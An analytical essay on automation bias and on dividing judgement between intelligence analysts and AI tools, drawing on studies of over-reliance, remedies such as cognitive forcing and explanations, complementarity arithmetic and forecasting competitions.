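Finding a cited source confirms that it exists, but the source may not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats invented sources and unsupported claims as separate failures. An analyst who confirms that every cited report exists may still miss a claim attributed to a report that doesn't make it. Numbers also need to be checked separately. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), an AI-assisted review of writing on software testing, describes a plan to use a different check for each kind of error. In one of its examples, an AI reports 70% positive opinions when a recount gives 47%.

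Omissions are the hardest of the four to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that was not there, but 40% of those in which it missed something. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from Matzen and colleagues, whose participants searched images for objects with a machine's help and found its misses harder to detect than its false alarms.

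Experience may not solve this problem. In Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists, also in the review, the less experienced ones made more commission errors, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Senior analysts may likewise be quicker to spot an absurd claim, such as the one about eleven bombers, but no better at noticing that a report is missing, such as the one about plywood.

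Some invented answers are also hard to spot because they answer the question so directly. The German soldiers' search tool, for example, offered an answer to trick questions whose right answer was "none". To expose such an error, someone has to check the sources and find that they contain no answer.

### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to supervise

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined how hard it is to check that a machine is right. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them on health care. In all 40, people could have done the task by hand and could have checked the automation, so the errors were avoidable. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, mostly believed that automation bias occurred only when people did several things at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people with a single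 task, typically a diagnosis, when the machine's output was hard to verify. This means that an analyst whose only task is checking summaries is still at risk.

Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is linked to mental load, though they warned that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control group. Romeo and Conti, describing their own review, report that greater accuracy makes the bias worse. People trust a more accurate machine more, and often stop evaluating its output when they think it is highly reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks and their shift is ending. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

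*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

#### A thousand summaries

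Take 1,000 machine summaries. With an older tool, 10% are wrong and the analyst catches 80% of the errors. A newer tool gets only 2% wrong, but she has relaxed and catches 30%. (The catch rates are invented.)

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 6 |
| Errors that survive | 20 | 14 |

The newer tool is still the better choice, since 14 errors reach the reader instead of 20. But it makes only a fifth as many errors as the older one, so only 4 would have reached the reader if the analyst had stayed as watchful as before.

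A smaller improvement in accuracy would have made things worse. With 5% of summaries wrong and 30% of errors caught, 35 errors per 1,000 summaries would go uncaught. At that catch rate, the new tool has to be wrong less than 2.9% of the time to let fewer errors through than the old one. The agency could also lose the benefit by using the tool more. If it produced about 1,430 summaries instead of 1,000, uncaught errors would rise from 14 to 20.

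The analyst's drop in vigilance may be a response to experience rather than laziness. If she reviews 50 summaries a day, she catches about four errors a day with the older tool, but only one every three or four days with the newer one. A larger share of her suspicions also turns out to be wrong. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, about a third of an analyst's objections would be justified if 10% of outputs were wrong, but only about 8% if 2% were wrong. In the second case, she would raise about eleven false alarms for every error she caught, so it would be natural for her to object less.

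An agency also cannot judge from accuracy alone how much human checking a tool needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at flagging its doubtful answers.

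### Security analysts and their alerts

Analysts in security operations centres watch computer networks for attacks. Like intelligence analysts, they face adversaries who want to mislead them, and they receive more alerts than they can examine properly. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) named over-reliance on language models as a central concern.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting alerts in a simulated centre with an AI tool that recommended a severity rating for each. The alerts included harmless events, clear attacks, borderline cases and some for which the tool's recommendation was misleading. Participants worked alone for one session and explained some of their decisions aloud, while software logged their choices and response times.

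Some participants accepted more and more of the tool's recommendations, decided faster and described later decisions as "obvious". Others received a misleading recommendation early on and stayed sceptical, checking by hand and often overriding the tool even after it had improved. Both patterns tended to last once formed. Participants were also more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations, and they began accepting recommendations automatically sooner when most came with high confidence.

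These results are suggestive at best, because Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and some participants were not security analysts. Their explanation of the scepticism also has a problem. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so everyone received the misleading recommendations at the same point. The sceptics may have been the people who noticed the early error, and people that careful would probably have overridden the tool more often anyway.

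An experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people, which Romeo and Conti describe, is better evidence because it varied whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. Explanations did not remove either effect. An agency that introduces a tool with an impressive demonstration may therefore make the tool's errors harder to catch, although demonstrating its failures first may lead people to underestimate it.

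### Remedies and their side effects

A remedy may simply make people more suspicious, so that they accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice. Let $p$ be the machine's accuracy, $a$ the share of wrong advice people accept and $r$ the share of right advice they reject. If accepting wrong advice does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the average harm per case is

$$H = k(1-p)\,a + p\,r$$

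A remedy is worth having if it lowers $H$, and an experiment that reports only $a$ cannot show whether it does.

#### Answering first

An analyst who writes down her own judgement before seeing the machine's first assesses the evidence without being influenced by it. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, described in Romeo and Conti's review, people assessed defendants' guilt with help from an AI. Those who saw the AI's judgement before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

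Cabitza and colleagues compared showing AI advice to 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists before and after they made their own diagnoses. Diagnoses were more accurate when the AI went first, but wrong advice also influenced the doctors more. Doctors who answered first sometimes kept their initial diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. When the AI agreed with them, they could come to trust its later advice too much.

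Answering first therefore seems to suit cases where wrong advice is common or especially harmful. But it takes time, because the analyst has to study every case herself. She cannot do this with imagery that she would open only if software flagged it.

#### Forced checking

Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice: having to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing explanations or the AI's uncertainty. When the advice was right, people did about as well with either approach, so cognitive forcing did not seem to make them reject much more good advice. Romeo and Conti note that people who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from cognitive forcing, and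 that participants preferred the simpler designs. An agency that chose its software by asking analysts which version they liked might therefore pick a less effective one.

Warnings can also prompt checking. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates on an AI dashboard. People who had learned that the system could make errors spent 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, against 48 in the control group, and clicked there almost twice as often. They spent about half as long on another level of the dashboard, so the warning mostly redirected their attention. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking. People who checked more thoroughly made better decisions, but they chose how much to check, so the checking itself may not have caused the improvement.

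Checking everything can backfire because the checkers make mistakes of their own. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a security centre in which analysts judge real attacks correctly 90% of the time. When they review only a small share of alerts, the centre acts on 97.1% of attacks and on 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, false alarms drop to 0.7%, but the centre acts on only 88.5% of attacks. The software detects 98.4% of attacks, and analysts who review all of these wrongly dismiss a tenth:

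$$0.984 \times 0.90 \approx 0.886$$

The 90% figure is an assumption, but the trade-off does not depend on its exact value. If missed attacks do much more harm than false alarms, a full review could leave the centre worse off.

#### Explanations

Mishra and colleagues measured both effects of explanations in four groups of 60 participants. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict on the price of a car. A second group also saw an explanation, a third also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and the fourth saw all of these.

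| What participants saw | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 56% | 32% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 64% | 28% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 60% | 28% | 63.9% |
| With both | 65% | 23% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their answers improved because the AI was right three times out of four. If accepting wrong advice did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the group with both additions would have caused slightly more harm per case than the group with neither (0.98 against 0.94). All four groups were right less often than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's advice.

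Explanations clearly raised acceptance of right advice, but the rise in acceptance of wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.52). Separate verdicts raised acceptance of both right advice (p = 0.004) and wrong advice (p = 0.040).

When the separate verdicts agreed, participants followed the AI more. When the verdicts conflicted, participants behaved much as if they had not seen them. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. But nobody told participants this, and trusting agreement was reasonable because agreement between two sources often is a good sign outside the laboratory. Their failure to react to conflict is more worrying for intelligence work, where an analyst's image software may identify an aircraft as a bomber while her text software identifies it as a transport.

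Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the machine's answer easier to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with 731 people working on maze puzzles. Romeo and Conti reviewed the wider literature and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy, and that designers should use them to encourage independent verification. Their review excluded preprints and conference papers, so it leaves out much of the recent work on language models, but the used-car results fit their conclusion.

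#### Source links

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations can increase people's reliance on language models, while sources can help them reject more wrong answers. Unlike an explanation, which is more of the machine's own words, a source gives the analyst something to compare those words with.

An analyst has to open a linked source before she can check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people may take a link as a sign of credibility and never click on it, and cites a study in which participants rarely clicked. People may also misreport how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

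Source links also lead only to evidence the machine used. An analyst who opens every source in the airfield summary can find an invented report or a wrong attribution, but not the omitted report about plywood aircraft. To help her find that, the tool would have to list the documents it retrieved but left out.

#### Hard questions

An analyst could ask a language model for the best evidence against its own answer. This might reveal the plywood report, but it also gives the model another chance to persuade her. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning problems with a model that researchers had told to defend a particular answer. These conversations changed people's minds much more often than a fixed hint that stated the answer. The model was more persuasive when defending a correct answer than a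 wrong one only if people were already confident in their own answer.

The experiment did not test adversarial questions as a remedy, and a model asked to attack its own answer may behave differently from one told to defend it. Until someone tests this, it seems safer for the analyst to look for answers to her hard questions in the original reports. For example, she might ask what the summary should contain if the aircraft were decoys, then search the reports for it.

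#### Training and feedback

Jones and colleagues also varied how often the model was right. In their first experiment, 123 students each held five conversations and learned after each one whether their final answer was correct. Across the experiments with feedback, a model with a good record persuaded people 67% of the time, and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the good model persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, but this difference was not reliable. People started out trusting the model and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of its errors.

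The participants were mostly solving puzzles with two possible answers, and few real tools are wrong every time. Still, the result is worrying for intelligence agencies, whose analysts may wait years to learn whether they or the machine was right. Agencies could provide this feedback by mixing questions from closed cases into analysts' work and telling them the answers soon afterwards.

Romeo and Conti report that Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 students feedback meant to calibrate their trust in a system for managing unmanned vehicles, but that the feedback did not help.

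Knowledge of the subject seems to help people catch a machine's errors, but it offers only partial protection. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, 40 students evaluated loans with an AI's help, and those who also received information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. In Dratsch's study, when the AI gave wrong advice, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

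Romeo and Conti also recommend teaching people about AI, partly because of Horowitz and Kahn's survey. But neither that survey nor the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues could show that such teaching reduces automation bias.

### When the machine catches the person

Machines can also check people's work. The CIA, for example, plans to use software that compares analysts' drafts with tradecraft standards. Much of the evidence on such tools comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with software that warned of dangerous choices. Correct warnings sharply reduced prescribing errors, but participants missed errors when the software failed to warn them and acted on its false alarms. Neither task complexity nor interruptions affected either problem.

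A checking tool can weaken the checks people already make. Suppose an analyst's drafts contain 100 errors and she finds 50 by rereading. A tool then flags 60 errors, and she corrects those. If she still rereads as carefully as before, she finds half of the other 40, and 20 remain. If she stops rereading, 40 remain, which is still fewer than the 50 left without the tool. But if the tool flags only 40 errors and she stops rereading, 60 remain, which is more than without the tool.

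False alarms do harm when they lead people to abandon a right judgement, but the results of *EduPanel* are encouraging. When the AI was right, experts revised their ratings to match it in 16% of 960 cases. When it was wrong, they made revisions in 21% of 312 cases, but the AI misled them in only about a sixth of those revisions, or roughly 4% of all cases where it was wrong. So the AI corrected experts at about four times the rate it misled them. They left most of their ratings unchanged, though, so they probably ignored some useful corrections.

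Such a tool could help an analyst most by pointing to something she can check quickly. If it warns that a paragraph contradicts report 3, she can open the report and see within a minute whether the software is right. A warning that a judgement seems overconfident gives her nothing to look up, so she has to decide whether to trust the software, with the same difficulties she already faces in judging its advice.

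## How judgement is divided between people and machines

An analyst and her software can check each other, but the agency still has to decide which answer to use when their answers differ. It could, for example, have the software identify all aircraft, have the analyst identify them all, or divide the work between them. The best choice depends on how accurate each is and whether they make the same mistakes.

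### From calculator to peer

*Human-machine Collaborative Decision-making*, a 2023 review by Ren and colleagues, presents a roadmap of how machines came to share in decisions. It describes today's intelligent machines as capable of acting as peers, and treats a machine's ability to collaborate with people as a sign of how intelligent it is. The roadmap leads towards what Ren and colleagues call "human-machine integration intelligence".

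Zhu (朱), Liu (刘) and colleagues (2025), in *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an Era of Human-Machine Symbiosis"), give a history that shows who held the decision in each period:

| Period | What the machine did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Large computers began to run mathematical models that had become too numerous for people to work through by hand | People |
| 1960s | Management information systems produced regular, structured reports | People, with no interactive help |
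| 1970s and 1980s | Decision support systems combined data with models and began to recommend answers in fields such as medicine and finance | People, with advice |
| Since 2000 | Machine learning found patterns, made predictions and adapted to its users | Still mostly people |

Machines' abilities have grown much faster than their authority to make decisions. In 1980 the information-systems researcher Ralph Sprague argued that a decision support system could inform decision-makers but not replace them. Zhu and colleagues report that people still have the final say in most settings. The researchers expect machines to take the lead more often as the technology improves.

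Scales of machine ability can obscure the difference between what a machine can do and what it is allowed to decide. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) grades AI agents from L0 to L5. L0 and L1 cover rule-following automation, and L2 introduces systems that learn and make decisions. L3 covers language models with memory and reflection, L4 adds independent learning, and L5 adds a personality and collaboration with other agents. According to the paper, a system can operate autonomously from L2 upwards. But a thermostat, at the bottom of the scale, switches on the heating without human approval, while an agency might use a far more capable language model only as an adviser.

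*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes person and machine in the same terms, as two agents that perceive a situation, understand it and predict what comes next, but it gives the person leadership and ultimate authority. The framework treats authority separately from ability, so the choice to put the person in charge needs its own justification when the machine is more accurate.

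### Fixed lists and changing allocations

The oldest method of dividing the work is to list what each side does best. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 list assigned tasks to "men" or "machines" according to their relative abilities. Modern versions list speed, memory and consistency as the strengths of machines, and adaptability, moral judgement and the ability to apply knowledge from one field to another as the strengths of people. In the airfield example, the software would search thousands of images and the analyst would work out why the bombers had arrived.

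Lists of what people and machines each do better go out of date. Fitts credited people with a superior ability to perceive patterns of light and sound, but agencies now use image-recognition software for some of that work. Such lists also compare average performance, which can hide differences between conditions. Software may identify aircraft better than an analyst overall but worse in snow, in which case neither should have the whole task.

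Later researchers divided the work more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level of automation for each function. An agency could then fully automate the search for aircraft but use software only to advise on their type. Daugherty and Wilson described a "missing middle" of activities that belong to neither people nor machines alone.

Other schemes change the allocation from case to case, and Xiong and colleagues describe several:

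- In chest X-ray diagnosis, an algorithm reports the chance of disease and a doctor checks the cases in which it is least confident.
- In severe-weather forecasting, the forecaster moves between four levels of automation as the hazard develops.
- In a self-driving car, control passes between driver and vehicle depending on the road and the driver's condition.
- In a repeated yes-or-no task, Dubois and Le Ny used a mathematical model of a person's trust and workload to decide how to involve her.

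Most of these schemes depend on knowing how difficult or uncertain a case is before anyone has solved it. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review by Xiong and colleagues, recommends that people lead when a task is open-ended and highly uncertain, that machines lead when uncertainty is lower, and that the two decide together when their strengths complement each other. It also describes a proposal by Saenz and colleagues that takes risk into account. In a well-defined process with severe risks, the machine does the work and a person monitors it. In an open problem with low risk, the two pass the decision back and forth and learn from each other.

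The minister's question about the bomber unit fits neither example, because it is open and the stakes are high. Xiong and colleagues also write about risks whose probabilities can be known in principle, which may not be true of a foreign government's intentions. The larger practical problem is that some hard cases look easy. A good plywood decoy produces a high-confidence "bomber" label, so the analyst would never see it under a rule that sends her only images with uncertain labels.

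### When a pair can beat its better member

Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. If an analyst identifies 70% of aircraft correctly and software identifies 80%, how much they could gain from working together depends on how often they fail on the same aircraft.

| Out of 100 aircraft | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
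|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the software right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the analyst right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Highest possible score | 94 | 85 |

If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score 94%. If they are both wrong in 15% of cases, perhaps because the analyst learned from the same images as the software, even perfect selection reaches only 85%. In general,

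$$A_{\text{max}} = 1 - P(\text{both wrong})$$

A supervisor cannot reach that ceiling from the two answers alone. Suppose the analyst and the software each report only "bomber" or "transport", the two types are equally common, and each adviser is as accurate on bombers as on transports. When the answers match, the supervisor has nothing to choose between. When they differ, the software is right in 24 of 38 cases, so the best policy is to side with it every time. The supervisor is then right in 56 + 24 = 80% of cases, the same as the software alone.

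To do better than the software, the supervisor has to know a fair amount about who is right in each case. If the errors are independent, the supervisor must settle more than 63% of the disagreements correctly. If the errors overlap, there are only 20 disagreements and the software is right in 15 of them, so the supervisor must get more than 75% right.

A vote can itself provide this information if the two advisers make different kinds of error. Suppose the airfield holds 50 bombers and 50 transports. The software identifies every bomber but mistakes 20 transports for bombers. The analyst recognises 45 bombers and only 25 transports. Their overall scores are still 80% and 70%. If their errors on each type are independent, a supervisor who reports a bomber only when both identify one will correctly identify 45 bombers and 40 transports, or 85% of the aircraft. The rule works because the supervisor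 knows that the software raises false alarms.

The useful knowledge can also come from the image (snow on the wings), from a well-calibrated score, or from evidence that only the person or only the machine has. If an informant has told the analyst that the unit is on leave, she has reason to doubt the label regardless of her skill at recognising aircraft.

### Four ways to share the decision

An agency can build this knowledge into its procedures in several ways. The figures below continue with the 70% analyst and the 80% software.

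#### The software advises

The analyst makes a first judgement, sees the software's label and then gives the final answer. The earlier reliance formula showed that she can beat the software only by telling the labels that correct her from those that mislead her. Xiong and colleagues report three arrangements from a study of skin cancer by Tschandl and colleagues. In one, dermatologists can use software in this way, as a second opinion on suspicious diagnoses.

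This arrangement keeps the analyst in practice and gives her a reason to look at the evidence. It also takes a lot of her time, since she has to study every image.

#### The software decides and refers hard cases

Software can classify the images it is confident about and send the rest to an analyst. Suppose it is confident about 60 of 100 images and gets 54 of them right. It would get 26 of the other 40 right, for a total of 80. If the analyst is right on 70% of those 40, she gets 28 right, which raises the total to 82, and she looks at only 40 images.

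Another analyst may also be right 70% of the time overall, but identify 80% of the clear images and only 55% of the doubtful ones. If the software refers its doubtful images to her, their combined score drops to 54 + 22 = 76. This is a realistic danger, because snow and netting make aircraft hard for both people and software to see. Before an agency sets up referrals, it should measure its analysts' accuracy on the images the software marks as doubtful, not just their overall accuracy.

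#### The two judge separately

If the analyst and the software each give a probability, the agency can average them. A confident answer then counts for more than a hesitant one, which is impossible with bare votes. Let $a$ be the analyst's probability, $m$ the software's, and $x$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between probability and outcome, where lower is better. For any single question,

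$$\left(\frac{a+m}{2}-x\right)^2 = \frac{(a-x)^2+(m-x)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-m)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the analyst's and the software's probabilities gives a Brier score (lower is better) at least as good as the mean of their separate scores, and the gain grows as the two disagree more. The average beats the better of the two over many questions only if their mean squared disagreement is more than twice the difference between their Brier scores. If the analyst scores 0.20 and the software 0.16, their probabilities need to differ by at least about 28 percentage points on a typical question. If they usually differ by 10 points, the average scores 0.1775, and the agency would do better to use the software alone.

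An unequal average is easier to justify. Giving the weaker forecaster a small weight helps if the average squared disagreement exceeds the difference in scores, which is half the threshold for an equal average. But the agency needs a record of scored judgements to know which forecaster is better.

The judgements must also be separate. An analyst who has seen the software's estimate of 90% will tend to move towards it, which reduces the disagreement that makes averaging useful.

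#### The analyst reviews everything

The software labels every aircraft and the analyst overturns labels she thinks are wrong. With two labels, overturning a wrong one fixes an error and overturning a right one creates one. If the software has accuracy $p$ and she overturns a share $c$ of its wrong labels and a share $f$ of its right ones, her review helps only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

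When software chooses between two labels and is right 80% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. If the software is right 95% of the time, that ratio must be more than 19. The experts who looked for planted errors in *EduPanel* had a ratio of 4.4. Reviewers with that ratio would improve two-label software only if its accuracy was below about 81%.

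Universal review becomes harder to justify as the software improves, although it seems the safest of the four arrangements. This would be true even if analysts stayed equally vigilant, and they tend to become less vigilant when machines are reliable. Universal review can still make sense if one type of error is much more harmful than the other and the analyst looks only for that type.

### What experiments find about pairs

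*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

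The average combines two opposite results. Where people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One explanation is that people who know the task better than the machine are also more likely to know when to ignore it. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had significantly better results than decision tasks, but they made up only about a tenth of the results.

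There are two reasons not to apply the meta-analysis's result to every pair. First, the "better member" is whichever of the two scored higher in that experiment. When person and machine are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, so the pair is compared with a slightly inflated standard. Second, almost none of the experiments gave person and machine separate parts of the job in advance, so the meta-analysis mostly tests advice and provides little evidence about referral or a sensible division of labour.

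Studies of newer models have found a similar shortfall. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 doctors work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the prompts for the solo runs, while the doctors had to work out how to use the tool themselves, so better training might close some of the gap. All four groups in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues were also less accurate than the model that advised them.

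*Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports a more favourable finding by information systems researcher Tian Lu that AI input improves people's decisions under certain conditions. Lu observes that experienced people and domain experts often resist AI, particularly when the stakes are high, while others rely on it too much. Improving on the decisions people make alone is a gain, but it is a less demanding standard than complementarity.

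The more accurate the software, the harder it is for an analyst to improve on it. If the analyst is still right 70% of the time but the software is right 95% of the time, again with independent errors, only the software is right in 28.5% of cases and only the analyst in 3.5%. She can therefore add at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, instead of 14. The pair will do better than the software alone only if whoever settles their disagreements gets more than about 89% of them right.

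A human advantage can disappear as software improves. Xiong and colleagues cite a well-known chess example in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both supercomputers and grandmasters. That result depended on how strong chess programs were at the time, and the programs have since improved far more than amateurs have. An agency that has measured complementarity should measure it again after upgrading its software.

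Analysts could remain useful as software improves for two reasons. They may make mistakes on different cases than the software does, so it is worth identifying the few times they are right to disagree with it. They may also have information that the software lacks, for example because security rules keep an informant's report off the network where the software runs. This second advantage will shrink if agencies give their software access to more sources.

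### Forecasts with known outcomes

Among tests of how people and machines share judgement, geopolitical forecasting is the closest to intelligence work. A question such as "Will the neighbouring country station bombers at this airfield before 1 March?" could also be the subject of an intelligence assessment, and the answer is known once the date has passed. Researchers can therefore score people, machines and combinations of the two against what happened. This was not possible in the German experiment on military intelligence, because it compared soldiers' judgements with those of experts.

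#### IARPA's hybrid competition

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and statistical models could forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 real questions. Some saw forecasts from statistical models, and others saw only historical data.

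The hybrid system, SAGE, was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the data, and SAGE improved further when it included the machine forecasts in its final average. It also gave more weight to forecasters with better records and corrected for overconfidence.

SAGE combined two of the arrangements above. The models advised the people, and an algorithm then averaged everyone's answers. Benjamin and colleagues add that a hybrid system may also need fewer people to cover a large number of questions. However, SAGE was compared with people working without machines, and its own machines were statistical models that could not read the news and worked best where there was a relevant series of past data.

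#### Language-model assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested assistants that can, at least in principle, reason about a question in words. They asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model instructed to follow the practices of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Others had a model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older model that gave no forecasts.

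An assistant that gave good advice and one that gave deliberately poor advice both improved accuracy over the control group, by 24 to 28%. Oddly, the poor advice helped about as much as the good advice. Perhaps people ignored the bad reasoning and used the facts, or talking through a question made them think harder. One unusual question strongly affected this result. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Six questions are too few to settle how much the quality of advice matters, but the experiment gives reason not to credit all of an improvement to an assistant's judgement.

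#### Averaging and advising compared

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. The models' combined forecast did not differ significantly in accuracy from the people's combined forecast. With only 31 questions, this doesn't establish that the two were equally accurate.

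In their second experiment, they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let the models revise their own. The models' forecasts became 17 to 28% more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

Here the machine received the advice and, like people, did not weight it correctly. It could detect that the human crowd disagreed with it, but it did not give that disagreement the right weight. This is a modest argument for agencies to collect the analyst's probability and the software's separately and combine them with a fixed rule.

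#### Machines alone

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of the two. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081 (lower is better), against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since, so models may already forecast better than superforecasters on questions of this kind.

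Taken at face value, the October 2025 scores also show why experts cannot assume that a machine will improve their forecasts. An equal average of the machine's and the superforecasters' forecasts would have beaten the superforecasters alone only if the two sets of probabilities typically differed by more than about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters are exceptional, so an agency that wants to know how its software compares with its own analysts has to test those analysts.

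These tournaments differ from intelligence work in ways that could favour either people or machines. Their questions have precise wording and a deadline, whereas a minister may ask something as vague as what a neighbouring country is "up to". Forecasters mostly use public information, which suits a language model. Governments usually have much more reason to deceive an intelligence service than to deceive tournament forecasters. A model that can search the web may also find other people's forecasts, so its score may partly reflect human judgement.

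### Who should be in charge when the machine is better?

If the software is more accurate than the analyst, giving her the final say will usually make decisions less accurate. Three arguments for doing so anyway each support something narrower than human control of every decision.

#### Deception

An adversary who learns how a recognition program works can build decoys that fool every copy of it. A human analyst may notice that a decoy bomber has not moved for a month or casts the wrong shadow.

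Suppose the software correctly identifies 90% of ordinary aircraft and 20% of decoys, while the analyst correctly identifies 75% and 50%. If 5% of the objects are decoys, the software is right 86.5% of the time and the analyst 73.75%. Having the analyst judge every object instead of the software would lower accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a mistake about a decoy did more than 9.5 times as much harm as a mistake about an ordinary aircraft, or if decoys made up more than a third of the objects.

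Those conditions could arise in practice. A false report of a bomber force could contribute to a war, and the adversary chooses how many decoys to build. Once the adversary realises that the agency relies on the software, it has a reason to build more. The software's past accuracy would then be a poor guide to its future accuracy, because the agency's reliance on it would have led to more decoys.

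The agency could do better by sending the analyst only the objects most likely to be decoys. If it identified every decoy, the analyst and the software together would be right 88% of the time. It could not use the software's confidence scores to identify them, because good decoys also score highly. It would need other grounds, such as a site's history of deception or the importance of the report. The agency should also send the analyst a random sample of high-confidence labels, so that an adversary cannot learn which images no one will examine.

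#### Unfamiliar cases

Xiong and colleagues report that doctors consistently outperformed AI on outliers and on new, complex and rare symptoms. They argue that people can use intuition and experience to adapt where a machine trained on past data fails. The neighbour's first deployment of a new aircraft would be such a case.

The sources cited for machines' weakness on unfamiliar cases are from 2020, and language models now handle many problems that are new to them. People also fail on unfamiliar cases, for example when an analyst's recognition manual is as old as the software's training data. Human control helps with new types of case only if the analyst handles them better than the software does. An agency can check this by testing both on recent examples it has withheld from them.

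#### Accountability

Somebody must be able to explain a wrong assessment to a minister or a court, and software can't be dismissed or prosecuted. Xiong and colleagues note that there is a lack of laws on sharing accountability between people and machines, and that people tend to blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. They leave open who should hold authority and who should answer for the outcome.

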